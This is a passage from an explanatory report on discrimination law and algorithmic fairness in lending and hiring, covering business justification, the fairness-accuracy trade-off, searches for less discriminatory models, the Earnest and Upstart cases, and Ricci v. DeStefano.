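where n is the number of employees in the study. With 100 employees the threshold is 0.2, so the test would account for at least 4% of the variation. With 10,000 it is 0.02, or 0.04% of the variation. A large company can therefore find a significant correlation for a test that tells it almost nothing about any applicant.

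*Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* points out that courts have often consulted the Guidelines but were never bound by them. In a summary of its plan to rescind them, quoted by the National Law Review, the EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies apply them.

### Accuracy at predicting the wrong target

Measuring a model's accuracy is much like running a criterion study with the label as the criterion, except that a court can reject the label, which a developer usually takes as given. Under the Guidelines, employers should examine their performance measures for anything that would unfairly alter one group's scores. The Albemarle Paper Company lost on this point, and a higher correlation between its tests and the same vague ratings would not have helped.

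Cofone (2025) observes in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that no data exist on who would be a good employee, so developers often predict how closely an applicant resembles people the company has already hired. They also tend to choose targets with plenty of data. For example, a company that has filled a particular post only a dozen times has too few cases to train a model, so it may use all its hires instead. This improves the model's measured accuracy but makes the target less relevant to the post.

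Length of service looks like a more objective target, and the Guidelines accept it if the employer can show that it matters for the job. It may well matter in a call centre where training is expensive and many people leave within months. But if women leave one team because its manager harasses them, a model trained to predict length of service will learn to score women lower. Its predictions could be correct, since women would leave sooner, but the employer would be rejecting female applicants because it had failed to protect the women it already employed.

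Even when the target is sound, it matters why a feature predicts it. A criterion study can validate a test without explaining why it works, and some correlations will be accidental. If a developer tries 1,000 irrelevant details from CVs, about 50 will be significant at the 5% level by chance. Testing those 50 on new employees will eliminate most of them, but it won't eliminate a detail that does predict success for a bad reason, such as customers' prejudice.

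Sargeant and Magnusson would treat a feature as legitimate only if it is part of the process that produces the outcome, not merely correlated with it. Hair length may help a lender predict repayment because it is linked to sex, but nobody has a plausible account of how it affects repayment. A postcode is legitimate for pricing flood insurance, because it carries information about rivers and terrain, but usually illegitimate for judging a university applicant. This is a sensible standard for developers, though it goes beyond what courts have clearly required. An employer who can prove that a test works but cannot explain why has at least part of a defence on both sides of the Atlantic.

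### Objective justification in the EU and the UK

European courts assess justification in steps. The standard wording comes from *Bilka* (1986), a case about part-time workers and a department store's pension scheme. The store said it wanted fewer part-timers because they tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays, so it used the pension to make full-time work more attractive. The Court of Justice held that such a policy must meet a real business need, and be both appropriate and necessary for meeting it. It left the German courts to decide whether the store's policy met these conditions.

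The UK Supreme Court applied that wording in *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2012). Mr Homer, a retired detective inspector, gave legal advice to the police. When he was 61, his employer introduced a new grading structure and reserved the top grade for people with law degrees. He could not have finished a law degree part-time before the normal retirement age of 65. The employer wanted to recruit and keep staff of the right quality, which was a legitimate aim.

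Lady Hale found that the tribunal had not examined the remaining steps separately. A degree requirement might attract better recruits without being a suitable way to keep people who were already doing the work well. It might also be unnecessary if the employer could exempt existing staff. Even a suitable and necessary rule had to be proportionate, so the tribunal had to weigh the rule's effect on Mr Homer's age group against the importance of the aim. The Court sent the case back to the tribunal to do so.

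The invented lender could easily satisfy the first two steps. Protecting repayment is a legitimate aim, and Sargeant and Magnusson quote a judgment that the mortgage market "could not survive" without it. The score is suitable because 90% of high scorers repay and only 40% of low scorers do. Necessity depends on whether the lender could protect itself in a less harmful way, which the next section covers. For the last step, a judge would weigh the money the lender saves against the number of people it refuses who would have repaid, and no accuracy figure combines the two. At the profits and losses assumed earlier, refusing the 600 low scorers in group B saves the lender $84,000 and turns away 240 such people.

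American courts do not separately weigh a practice's harm to the group against its benefit to the business. After finding that the practice is a business necessity, they consider only the alternatives to it.

### When money is the only reason

In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a case about Irish civil servants who had shared jobs, the Court of Justice held that an employer cannot justify indirect discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. British courts follow this principle but have softened it. In *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that the probation service could slow pay rises, which disadvantaged younger staff, because it had to stay within a budget that the government had cut. It is hard to distinguish needing to balance a budget from wanting to save money, and a well-advised employer will usually say that it needed to balance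 its budget.

Cost matters more in the United States. Four Supreme Court justices wrote in 1988 that it is relevant to whether an alternative practice would serve the employer equally well. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* finds that lawmakers and courts generally defer to decision-makers' interests, and cites the Supreme Court's remark in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act is not meant to force housing authorities to reorder their priorities.

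The difference could decide a case in which a lender can recognise more of B's creditworthy applicants by checking bank statements, at $15 per application. An American lender could argue that the extra expense makes this a worse alternative. In Europe the expense would be relevant, but the lender would also need another reason.

### Earnest and the college default rate

On July 10, 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). The terms are in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, filed in state court. Earnest denied the allegations and made no admissions.

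Until September 13, 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of each college's average rate of loan defaults. The model converted this rate into a subscore that counted toward the applicant's total score, and applicants with higher totals got lower interest rates. Two graduates with the same income and debts could therefore get different offers because their colleges' former students had defaulted at different rates. The state alleged that the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms.

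A lender could try to defend its use of the default rate at an applicant's college. Colleges differ in how well they prepare students for work, and the default rate may reflect some of that difference. But a lender that already knows an applicant's income and repayment history would have to show what the college's rate adds. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's staff chose the model's variables and weights on the hypothesis that they predicted default, without firm procedures for checking whether they did, and the company never tested its models for disparate impact. If the office is right, Earnest lacked the evidence it would need to justify using the variable.

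A later model, as the state's complaint describes it, has a clearly bad target. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the refinancing model, guided by a five-page list of factors with no instructions for balancing them. An underwriter might offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. The state alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model could perfectly predict what Earnest would have decided in the past and still be poor at predicting who will repay.

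Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed not to use a college's default rate or rank in any model. It also dropped a rule that had automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card, and agreed to test its underwriting models for fair lending every year and to report to the state.

No court ruled on whether the default rate was justified, and the settlement contains no figures for the size of the disparity or for how well the variable predicted default. The state relied partly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whose regulation no longer recognises the effects test. It also relied on its own consumer protection statute, which the federal change does not affect.

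### Conditional estimation parity

Sargeant and Magnusson try to put part of the justification step into a formula, the conditional estimation parity that came up earlier with the pension charge in *Manhart*. If ε is an applicant's estimation error (the estimated chance of some outcome minus the true chance), it requires

E[ε | x_l, x_p] = E[ε | x_l]

where x_l stands for the applicant's legitimate features, x_p for the protected characteristic, and E for an average.

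Two towns have loan applicants from groups A and B who all have the same income, debts and type of job. In the first town, 80% of these applicants in each group would repay, but a lender's outdated records lead its model to estimate 80% for A and 65% for B. The average error is zero for A and −15 points for B. In the second town, the model makes the same estimates, and they are correct because applicants from B repay less often for some reason that the three features don't capture. Only the first model violates conditional estimation parity, although a measure that compared only the estimates would treat the two models alike.

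Sargeant and Magnusson argue that the modeller is responsible for estimation errors, whereas some uncertainty about the future would remain even with a perfect model. This distinction matters legally because a lender whose own bad data leads it to penalise group B will struggle to show that doing so is proportionate.

The formula covers much less of the law than this suggests. An analyst must decide which features are legitimate before using it, and that decision is a large part of what the parties would dispute. The formula also ignores the cut-off. A lender with flawless estimates could require an 85% chance of repayment when 75% is enough to break even, refuse many people it had no need to refuse, and still satisfy the formula.

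Establishing true probabilities is also difficult, as the Finnish case shows. Sargeant and Magnusson conclude that Svea's model violated conditional estimation parity because the tribunal saw no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between Finnish and Swedish speakers. But the tribunal was deciding which differences a lender may use. It did not measure how often each group repaid, and a legal ban on a variable cannot change those rates.

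A second proposed check for the target measures the distance between an applicant's chance of the recorded outcome and their chance of the outcome that matters, then compares that distance between groups. This would catch the company whose managers gave good ratings to 60% of men and 40% of women when 60% of each did the job well, because the distance is zero for men and positive for women. It would miss managers who overrated men and underrated women by the same amount, because the distance would be the same for both groups.

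### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Many researchers and companies assume that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. In hiring, industrial psychologists call this the diversity–validity dilemma, because some of the tests that best predict job performance also have the most unequal results. If greater fairness always reduced accuracy, an employer could answer most discrimination claims by saying that any fairer model would serve its needs less well.

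Cofone calls the general claim that fairness and accuracy trade off a myth. His main argument is that accuracy is always measured against a chosen target. Police arrest Black suspects more readily than white ones, so a model that predicts rearrest perfectly would still overstate how often Black defendants reoffend. Adjusting the model would lower its measured accuracy but might bring its predictions closer to actual reoffending. He accepts that the trade-off is real when three conditions are all met: the definition of fairness does not include accuracy, the target closely tracks what the decision-maker cares about, and the target is unbiased.

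Critics can reply with simple mathematics. The best model that satisfies an extra condition cannot beat the best model available without it, provided both are judged by the same sound target. Repayment is a fairly sound target, and the lending example shows what equal approval rates would cost:

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Correct decisions | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
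| Approve all high scorers | 800 | 400 | 1,560 of 2,000 (78%) | $72,000 |
| Equal rates, by also approving 400 low scorers in B | 800 | 800 | 1,480 of 2,000 (74%) | $16,000 |
| Equal rates, by refusing 400 high scorers in A | 400 | 400 | 1,240 of 2,000 (62%) | $48,000 |

Both ways of equalising the rates reduce accuracy and profit. Lending more to B gives more correct decisions than lending less to A, but lending less to A makes more money because a default costs the lender three times what a repaid loan earns. So accuracy is a poor substitute for the business need even when the label is sound.

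Cofone's first condition favours his own position too much. He argues that measures such as equal opportunity cannot conflict with accuracy because they are defined in terms of it. But accuracy can be equal across groups without being high. The cheapest way for the lender to reach equal opportunity is to refuse about 267 high scorers in A, which would cost it $16,000 and help nobody in B. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, whom Cofone cites among his opponents, warns that equalising error rates in criminal justice might add so many errors overall that communities of colour end up worse off.

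His argument is stronger for hiring, where targets are often bad. Even there, a company can know that its labels are biased without knowing which people were misjudged. The model trained on those managers' ratings misses 20 capable women. If the company evens up the numbers by adding 20 women at random from the 60 with poor ratings, it can expect about 7 of them to be capable and 13 not. The share of all 200 people it judges correctly would fall from 90% to about 87%. If it instead used better evidence, such as a work sample, to find the 20 women the managers had overlooked, that share would rise to 100%. In both cases, accuracy measured against the managers' ratings would fall from 100% to 90%.

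## Less discriminatory alternatives: searching for an equally good model with a smaller gap

Equalising approval rates would cost the invented lender money if it kept its current score. But another model might be as profitable and leave a smaller gap. If so, a company can still lose in court after justifying its practice. In the United States, the claimant normally has to show that such an alternative exists. In Europe, the defendant must prove that its practice is necessary, which is difficult if a less harmful one would have worked as well.

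### Model multiplicity

In *Dothard*, the prison case, the alternative to a height rule was a strength test, which somebody would have had to design. A developer with a trained model can produce hundreds of alternatives by retraining it. Many will be about equally accurate but produce different decisions for individuals and groups. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) treats two models as equivalent if their performance on the same test data differs by less than a threshold, ε.

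Equally accurate models can make different mistakes. The lender's model is wrong about 440 of its 2,000 applicants. Another model could be wrong about a different 440, which would probably change the two groups' approval rates. A nearly perfect model makes few mistakes, so changing which mistakes it makes can't shrink the gap in approval rates much.

Suppose the lender's engineers find a second model:

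| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Impact ratio | Defaults | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 800 (80%) | 400 (40%) | 0.50 | 120 | $72,000 |
| Second model | 740 (74%) | 460 (46%) | 0.62 | 120 | $72,000 |

On these figures, the lender has no business reason to prefer the first model. A European court could well find that model unnecessary and therefore unlawful. In the US, a mortgage applicant could make a similar argument, but a car loan applicant may no longer have a federal claim. Title VII makes an employer liable when it "refuses" to adopt an alternative, so an employer that found a better model and chose not to use it is in a weaker legal position than one that never knew about it.

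The second model would still fail the four-fifths rule. That does not disqualify it, since an alternative only has to reduce the disparity. It also gives the lender no lasting protection, because a claimant could look for a third model. (Whether a lender may choose a model for its effect on a racial group is a separate question.)

### Ways to search

Training usually involves chance, because the program may start from random numbers, generated from a "seed", or learn from a random sample of the records. In the simplest search, developers repeat the training with new seeds or samples, discard models that are not accurate enough, and keep the remaining model with the smallest gap. They need to know applicants' groups only when comparing the finished models.

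A developer can also make the gap part of what the model learns to avoid. Instead of minimising prediction error alone, the program minimises

error + w × gap

where a larger weight w buys a smaller gap, often at some cost in accuracy. A related method sets a ceiling on the gap. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, used the software package Fairlearn with a ceiling of 20 percentage points. Its models tended to have smaller gaps than ordinary ones, but they still varied, so retraining remained worthwhile.

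Talia Gillis and colleagues use integer programming for linear models, which add up points for each feature. Their program treats each approval as 1 and each refusal as 0, and searches for weights that reduce the gap while keeping wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals within set limits. It can sometimes find the least discriminatory linear model, but only for the dataset it was given.

Developers can also vary the inputs, the treatment of missing data and the settings that control training. The number of searches may matter as much as the method. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) reports that one vendor, FairPlay, found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some in 300.

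### Why a good test result is not enough

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves that measured performance cannot by itself define a less discriminatory alternative. If no two applicants are identical, it is always possible to write a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another. The invented lender could use a rule that approves everyone in the old records who repaid, plus everyone who has applied since. The rule would make no mistakes on the old records and show no gap among the new applicants, but it would be useless for deciding whom to lend to next.

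No court would accept that rule, but no clear line separates it from ordinary models that memorise their data. A model that copies the outcome of the most similar past case also predicts its own training records correctly. Developers guard against memorisation by testing models on records they held back from training. By the time of a lawsuit, the claimant's expert may have used all the available data to find the alternative, leaving no records for a fair test.

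Laufer and colleagues define an alternative as a model that one can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap. Models of the same type are fairly easy to compare, because their results on a representative dataset are the best available guide to future performance. It is harder to compare a simple formula with a large neural network, which may look better only because it has learned chance patterns in the data.

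The date of the data matters too. Suppose two models looked the same before launch and the lender chose one arbitrarily. A year later, the applicants' records show that the other would have left a smaller gap. A claimant who relied on those records would be choosing the alternative model with hindsight. Laufer and colleagues would judge the lender's past conduct by what it could have known before launch, but use all the data to decide which model it should adopt now. This sensibly separates liability from remedy, though they leave open what a court should do when the two tests favor different models.

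### How far the gap can shrink

A company might argue that no rule with equal selection rates could serve it as well. Laufer and colleagues work out when that is true. They measure a rule's usefulness as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the shares of repayers and defaulters whom the lender approves, and λ is the weight it gives to approving defaulters. If group A has the higher base rate, some rule with equal selection rates can match the existing one whenever the existing rule's U is no higher than

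U* = 1 − min(n_A ÷ n₊, λ × n_B ÷ n₋) × (p_A − p_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and who would default, and p_A and p_B are the base rates.

At the lender's assumed profits and losses, λ is 9/7, because lending to all 600 defaulters would lose $180,000 and lending to all 1,400 repayers would earn $140,000. U* is 1 − (1,000 ÷ 1,400) × 0.2, or about 0.86, while the lender's present model scores 0.51. A perfect predictor that refused 200 of A's repayers to equalise the rates would still earn $120,000, compared with $72,000 for the present model.

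That comparison assumes someone already knows who will repay. Using its existing score, the lender could equalise the rates only by cutting its profit to $48,000 or less. The theorem shows that a fair and equally profitable rule is mathematically possible, but a claimant would still need one that a lender could build from real data. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

They also show that finding out whether any less discriminatory rule exists is NP-complete, even for a company that knows everything about its applicant population. Their proof shows that the search is at least as hard as deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every long list. The result is a weak excuse for not searching, because a fast method can come as close as one likes to the smallest possible gap. If courts ignored improvements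 of less than one percentage point, a company within a point of the best rule would be safe. But the method requires complete knowledge of the applicant population, and a real company has only a sample.

### What simple retraining achieved

To see how much a cheap search could do, Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 models for each combination of dataset, model type and search method. One dataset was the 1994 census data described earlier, which they used to predict who earned more than $50,000. They repeatedly drew 100 of the models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of people and measured its results on another. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the models drawn:

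| Model type (census data) | What changed in retraining | Change in gap, percentage points | Change in U | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Sample of records | −4.5 | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Sample of records | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest | Sample of records | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

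All four reductions were statistically significant. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression lost some usefulness. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, no method reduced it significantly. The invented lender's 12-point improvement is much larger than any of these reductions, so a real lender would probably need a more ambitious search to match it.

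The last column matters for lawsuits because a company choosing among random forests in good faith would pass over the model that later proved least discriminatory about two times in three. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing companies for considering and rejecting such a model. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model could be evidence that the company knew of an alternative and refused it. Both points hold if the court looks at the test results the company had when it chose.

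### When a developer may stop

Critics of these searches complain that they have no natural end, since one more model might always be better. Hays and colleagues offer a stopping rule. A developer continues while the expected reduction in the gap from one more model is worth the cost of training it. The developer can't know that expected reduction, but can calculate a ceiling for it. After t models, if the smallest gap so far is u, the ceiling is

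u × [1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

where α is the accepted risk of error, here 5%. The part in square brackets limits the chance that the next model will beat the best so far. Multiplying by u assumes the most favourable case, in which any better model removes the gap completely. The developer can check the ceiling after every model without weakening the guarantee, and can show the result to a court.

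If the lender's smallest gap after 101 models is 28 points, the next model has at most a 7.3% chance of beating it, and the expected reduction in the gap is at most 2 points. If the smallest gap is still 28 points after 1,001 models, the expected reduction is at most about 0.3 points.

When Hays and colleagues tried the rule on public datasets about income, employment and mortgages, the gap often varied by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, training another reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Developers following the rule would typically have continued for tens of models beyond the ideal stopping point. The researchers estimate that training about 4 million models cost them $165. But they trained each model on at most 3,000 records, and they expect less variation and higher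 costs at real lenders, which have far more data.

The certificate also depends on how much the company values a smaller gap. Suppose each model costs $50 to train and the smallest gap stays at 28 points. A lender that values each point at $100 could stop after about 500 models, while one that values it at $5,000 would need about 38,000. The researchers leave that value for others to settle, but they note that an outsider could infer from when a company stopped how little it valued further improvement. A certificate also covers only one way of searching, so training ten thousand models with new random seeds would not excuse a lender that never tried different inputs.

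### What an outsider needs

A claimant who must prove that an alternative exists may have no access to the model, its training data or enough computing power to build a rival. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a way to show that a better model exists without building it. The outsider would need four things:

- test data
- a small sample of the training data
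- an estimate of the contested model's size
- an estimate of how much data the developer used to train it

The outsider then trains as few as seven small models with different penalties on the gap. Their results trace the Pareto frontier, the curve of the best performance available at each size of gap. A formula predicts how the curve moves as models and datasets grow, so the outsider can extrapolate it to the size of the contested model. If that model lies far from the predicted curve, the developer could have found a fairer one that performed as well.

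The method greatly reduces the data and computing a claimant would need, but Cen and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data. Their derivation also assumes that the protected characteristic is independent of the other inputs, but proxies cause trouble because they are statistically related to it. The researchers expect the formula to hold even when that assumption fails, and it did in their simulations. They acknowledge that a court might not accept a predicted curve as proof, in which case a claimant could still use it to argue for fuller access.

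### The argument for a duty to search

Black and colleagues think companies should do most of the searching. They argue that anyone who uses a model for hiring, lending or housing should have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before deploying it, and adopt what the search finds. Developers already train many candidate models and compare their accuracy, so also comparing their gaps adds little work. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap almost always exists, so Black and colleagues see little sense in calling the first model "necessary" when nobody has looked for another.

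A company would need processes for obtaining or inferring demographic data, measuring disparities before and after launch, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. How much it should spend would depend on industry practice and the size of the disparity. If it should never have launched a model, it could not cite the money already spent on that model as an excuse.

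Title VII requires the complaining party to demonstrate the alternative, which is the obvious objection to putting that burden on the employer. Black and colleagues respond with older and looser authority. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. *Albemarle* later described alternatives as something the worker could prove, but did not expressly relieve the employer of its earlier burden. In 2006, an appeals court in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* still treated the absence of alternatives as part of the employer's defence.

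This makes the duty arguable under Title VII, but the statute's text favours employers, and the Uniform Guidelines, which also told employers to look for alternatives, are losing federal support. The proposal has a stronger answer to the US housing department's reason for placing the burden on claimants in 2013, which was that neither side should have to prove a negative. Under the proposed duty, a company would only have to show that it searched reasonably, and the claimant could still produce a model that the company missed.

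Courts also disagree about how good an alternative must be. Some require it to be "equally effective", as the Justice Department now does, while bank regulators have accepted "approximately equally effective". The housing department rejected strict equality in its 2013 rule. Black and colleagues try to avoid the dispute by considering only models of equal accuracy, but they treat accuracies within a margin ε as equal, and someone must choose that margin. A company can also reduce the number of qualifying alternatives by adding requirements to its definition of good performance, so Black and colleagues would make the company justify each requirement.

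A smaller gap may also disappear on new data. If the law rewards companies for reporting smaller gaps, they may report gaps measured on the training data, which Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall call "D-hacking". Requiring a significant improvement on records held back from training is a good safeguard when a company searches for a model before launch.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's platform uses machine learning to assess and price consumer loans, which banks and investors fund. Its model considers applicants' education as well as their finances. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the findings but began grouping colleges by graduates' incomes instead of entrance-test scores. The CFPB separately required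 Upstart to research less discriminatory models that would meet its business needs.

On December 1, 2020, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil rights organisation) appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Their agreement was to run for two years from the monitor's first report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* uses only public reports in its account of the monitorship, though two of its co-authors advised the Fund during that period.

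Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the main tests. The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but its method could not rule out that a combination of inputs was. It found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', the threshold below which it looked for less discriminatory alternatives. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart attributed such disparities to "decades of racial inequities, including credit scores".

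The monitor searched combinations of Upstart's existing inputs and adjusted the training settings. It would not recommend a model that created a significant disparity for another group or performed meaningfully worse. To judge performance, it estimated the uncertainty in Upstart's own measure, which combines the risk of default with the risk that a borrower repays early and pays less interest. The 68% range extended 10 points either side of the current model's average, and the 95% range extended 20.

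Black and colleagues recount that one alternative significantly reduced the approval gaps for both Black and Hispanic applicants and stayed within the narrower range. Another reduced the gaps further but stayed only within the wider range. Upstart had already replaced the model under review by the time the monitor published these results in September 2022, so the monitor asked it to apply the same method to future models.

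Upstart rejected the monitor's test of equal performance. Suppose the current model's results on five sets of borrowers vary between 980 and 1,018 points, and an alternative does 6 points worse on every set. The monitor would count the models as equivalent, because 6 points is within the range of uncertainty. Upstart would compare the models on each set and see a small but consistent loss. It argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because the lenders and investors who supply its capital are sensitive to errors.

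Upstart's comparison is a better test of whether one model is less accurate. But as the monitor argued, a consistent loss of accuracy can still be too small to matter. The monitor's uncertainty range is also an imperfect measure of whether a loss matters, because more test data would narrow the range without changing what a 6-point loss costs. Estimating that cost directly would be better. The monitor tried this, with mixed results. It expected an alternative model to benefit Upstart directly, but the effects on Upstart's lenders and investors might hurt the company later. The alternative was practically indistinguishable from the current model at predicting default alone.

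Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) concedes that a court might side with Upstart. It warns that if an alternative must match the current model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, because they have already tuned the current model to the measure they use for the comparison. The monitor had often seen fairer models lose some accuracy, which makes Black and colleagues' "almost always" look optimistic unless "equal" allows some tolerance. Some lenders accept a fairer model if its accuracy falls by no more than they would tolerate before rebuilding a model for other reasons, perhaps 5%.

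Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including a search whenever a group's impact ratio falls below 0.9. It also developed a newer method, in which one model learns to reduce the disparities that a second model detects. It planned to use this method to reduce disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.8, citing operating costs.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved (Student Borrower Protection Center, *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance*, 2024). All the parties asked regulators to explain when a lender must adopt a less discriminatory model. Two years later, the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. That test was the federal rule under which the question would have arisen for most of Upstart's loans.

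## When correcting a model for fairness is itself discrimination

A lender can't narrow a gap between groups without considering group membership at some stage, and discrimination law restricts decisions based on it. A correction can therefore lead to a discrimination claim from someone in the group that used to do better. The legal risk depends largely on when the lender uses the protected characteristic.

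### Three places to intervene

Developers can change the data, the training or the decisions, and Weerts and colleagues give examples of each. One way to change the data is to relabel borderline cases until the groups' base rates match. In the lending example, developers could mark 100 repayers in group A as defaulters and 100 defaulters in group B as repayers, so that both groups appear to repay 70% of the time. This makes sense only if the original records were wrong, because otherwise the model would learn from outcomes that never happened.

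During training, developers can penalise the gap, as in some of the searches described earlier. After training, they can leave the model unchanged and give each group its own cut-off.

| Where developers intervene | Example | Needs groups during development | Needs the applicant's group to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Relabel borderline cases | Yes | No |
| Data | Replace an unreliable label | Not necessarily | No |
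| Training | Penalise the gap | Yes | No |
| Decisions | Separate cut-offs | Yes | Yes |

### Equal approval rates in the lending example

Suppose the lender decides to approve 60% of each group. Its score has only two values, so it has to pick some people by lottery:

| | High scorers approved | Low scorers approved | Total approved | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 600 (60%) | 60 |
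| Group B | 400 of 400 | 200 of 600 | 600 (60%) | 160 |

Compared with the original policy, the lender refuses 200 more people in A, each with a 90% chance of repaying, and approves 200 more in B, each with a 40% chance. Defaults rise from 120 to 220, and expected profit falls from $72,000 to $32,000.

A researcher could call this fair because it satisfies demographic parity exactly. If past discrimination explains why B repays less often, the researcher might add that the lender should not carry that disadvantage forward. The share of B's repayers who get loans also rises from 60% to 73%.

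A court would start with one of the 200 high scorers in A whom the lender now refuses. Every high scorer in B got a loan, so this applicant would have got one too but for belonging to A. The 200 low scorers in A have a similar complaint, because the lender approved a third of B's low scorers and none of A's. In Britain, good intentions would not help the lender, just as they did not help the council in *James*. Nor could the lender defend treating the groups differently as more accurate, because a given score means the same chance of repayment in both.

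Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that separate cut-offs give the most accurate decisions possible for any chosen limit on the gap in selection rates, assuming the developer knows everyone's true probability of success. To close a gap, the developer has to turn some approvals in group A into refusals, or some refusals in group B into approvals. Changing the decisions nearest the original cut-off reduces accuracy least, and those are the decisions that separate cut-offs change.

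### The ban on adjusting test scores

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported applicants' results on an aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group. A Black applicant and a white applicant with the same percentile could have quite different raw scores. Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The ban, now in *§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code, forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

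The ban contains no exception for good motives, and the same section rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. An employer that gave Black and white applicants different cut-offs on an online test would almost certainly break the ban. The section does not define "test", so it is less clear whether a model that ranks CVs counts as one.

The ban can stop an employer from making a test more accurate. Suppose women do a job as well as men who score five points higher on the test. Adding five points to every woman's score would improve the test's predictions, but the ban forbids it because it adjusts scores by sex. The employer would have to change the questions instead.

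Credit law has no identical ban, but the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) says age is the only prohibited basis a credit scoring system may use as a variable.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultancy $100,000 to design the exams. The consultants interviewed serving officers, rode along with them and surveyed a disproportionate number of minority firefighters to avoid unintentionally favouring white candidates. One candidate, Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, said he studied for 8 to 13 hours a day and spent more than $1,000 on study materials and paying a neighbour to record them.

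The results were very unequal:

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The city's rules limited each promotion to the three highest scorers, so for the 15 vacancies it could consider 17 white candidates, two Hispanic candidates and no Black candidates. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. After five public meetings, the civil service board split 2–2, which left the results uncertified. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, then sued.

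The trial judge sided with the city, reasoning that it had treated everyone alike by promoting nobody. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), five U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had acted because of race, whatever its ultimate aim, so the question was whether fear of a disparate-impact claim could excuse that action. The firefighters argued that it never could, and the city argued that good faith was enough. Kennedy chose a standard between the two, requiring an employer to have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act.

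The pass rates did not meet that standard, although some impact ratios were far below 0.8, because a gap is only the first step of a claim. The Court found that the exams were job-related, and it rejected the three alternatives that the city proposed:

- **Reweighting.** The written exam counted for 60% and the oral exam for 40%. Weights of 30% and 70% would have let the city consider three Black candidates. The Court saw no evidence that these weights were equally valid, and thought that changing them could well violate the ban on adjusting scores.
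- **Banding.** Rounding scores to whole numbers would have created ties and made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. The Court held that doing this after seeing the results, in order to raise minority scores, would violate the ban.
- **An assessment centre.** Candidates would have acted out typical tasks. The main evidence for this option was a brief comment by a competitor of the consultancy, who had not studied the exams in detail.

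The timing of the city's decision mattered. The Court said that Title VII allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven acted after candidates had spent months studying under rules it had announced. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the city could have chosen the 30/70 weights at the start partly because it expected them to produce a smaller gap.

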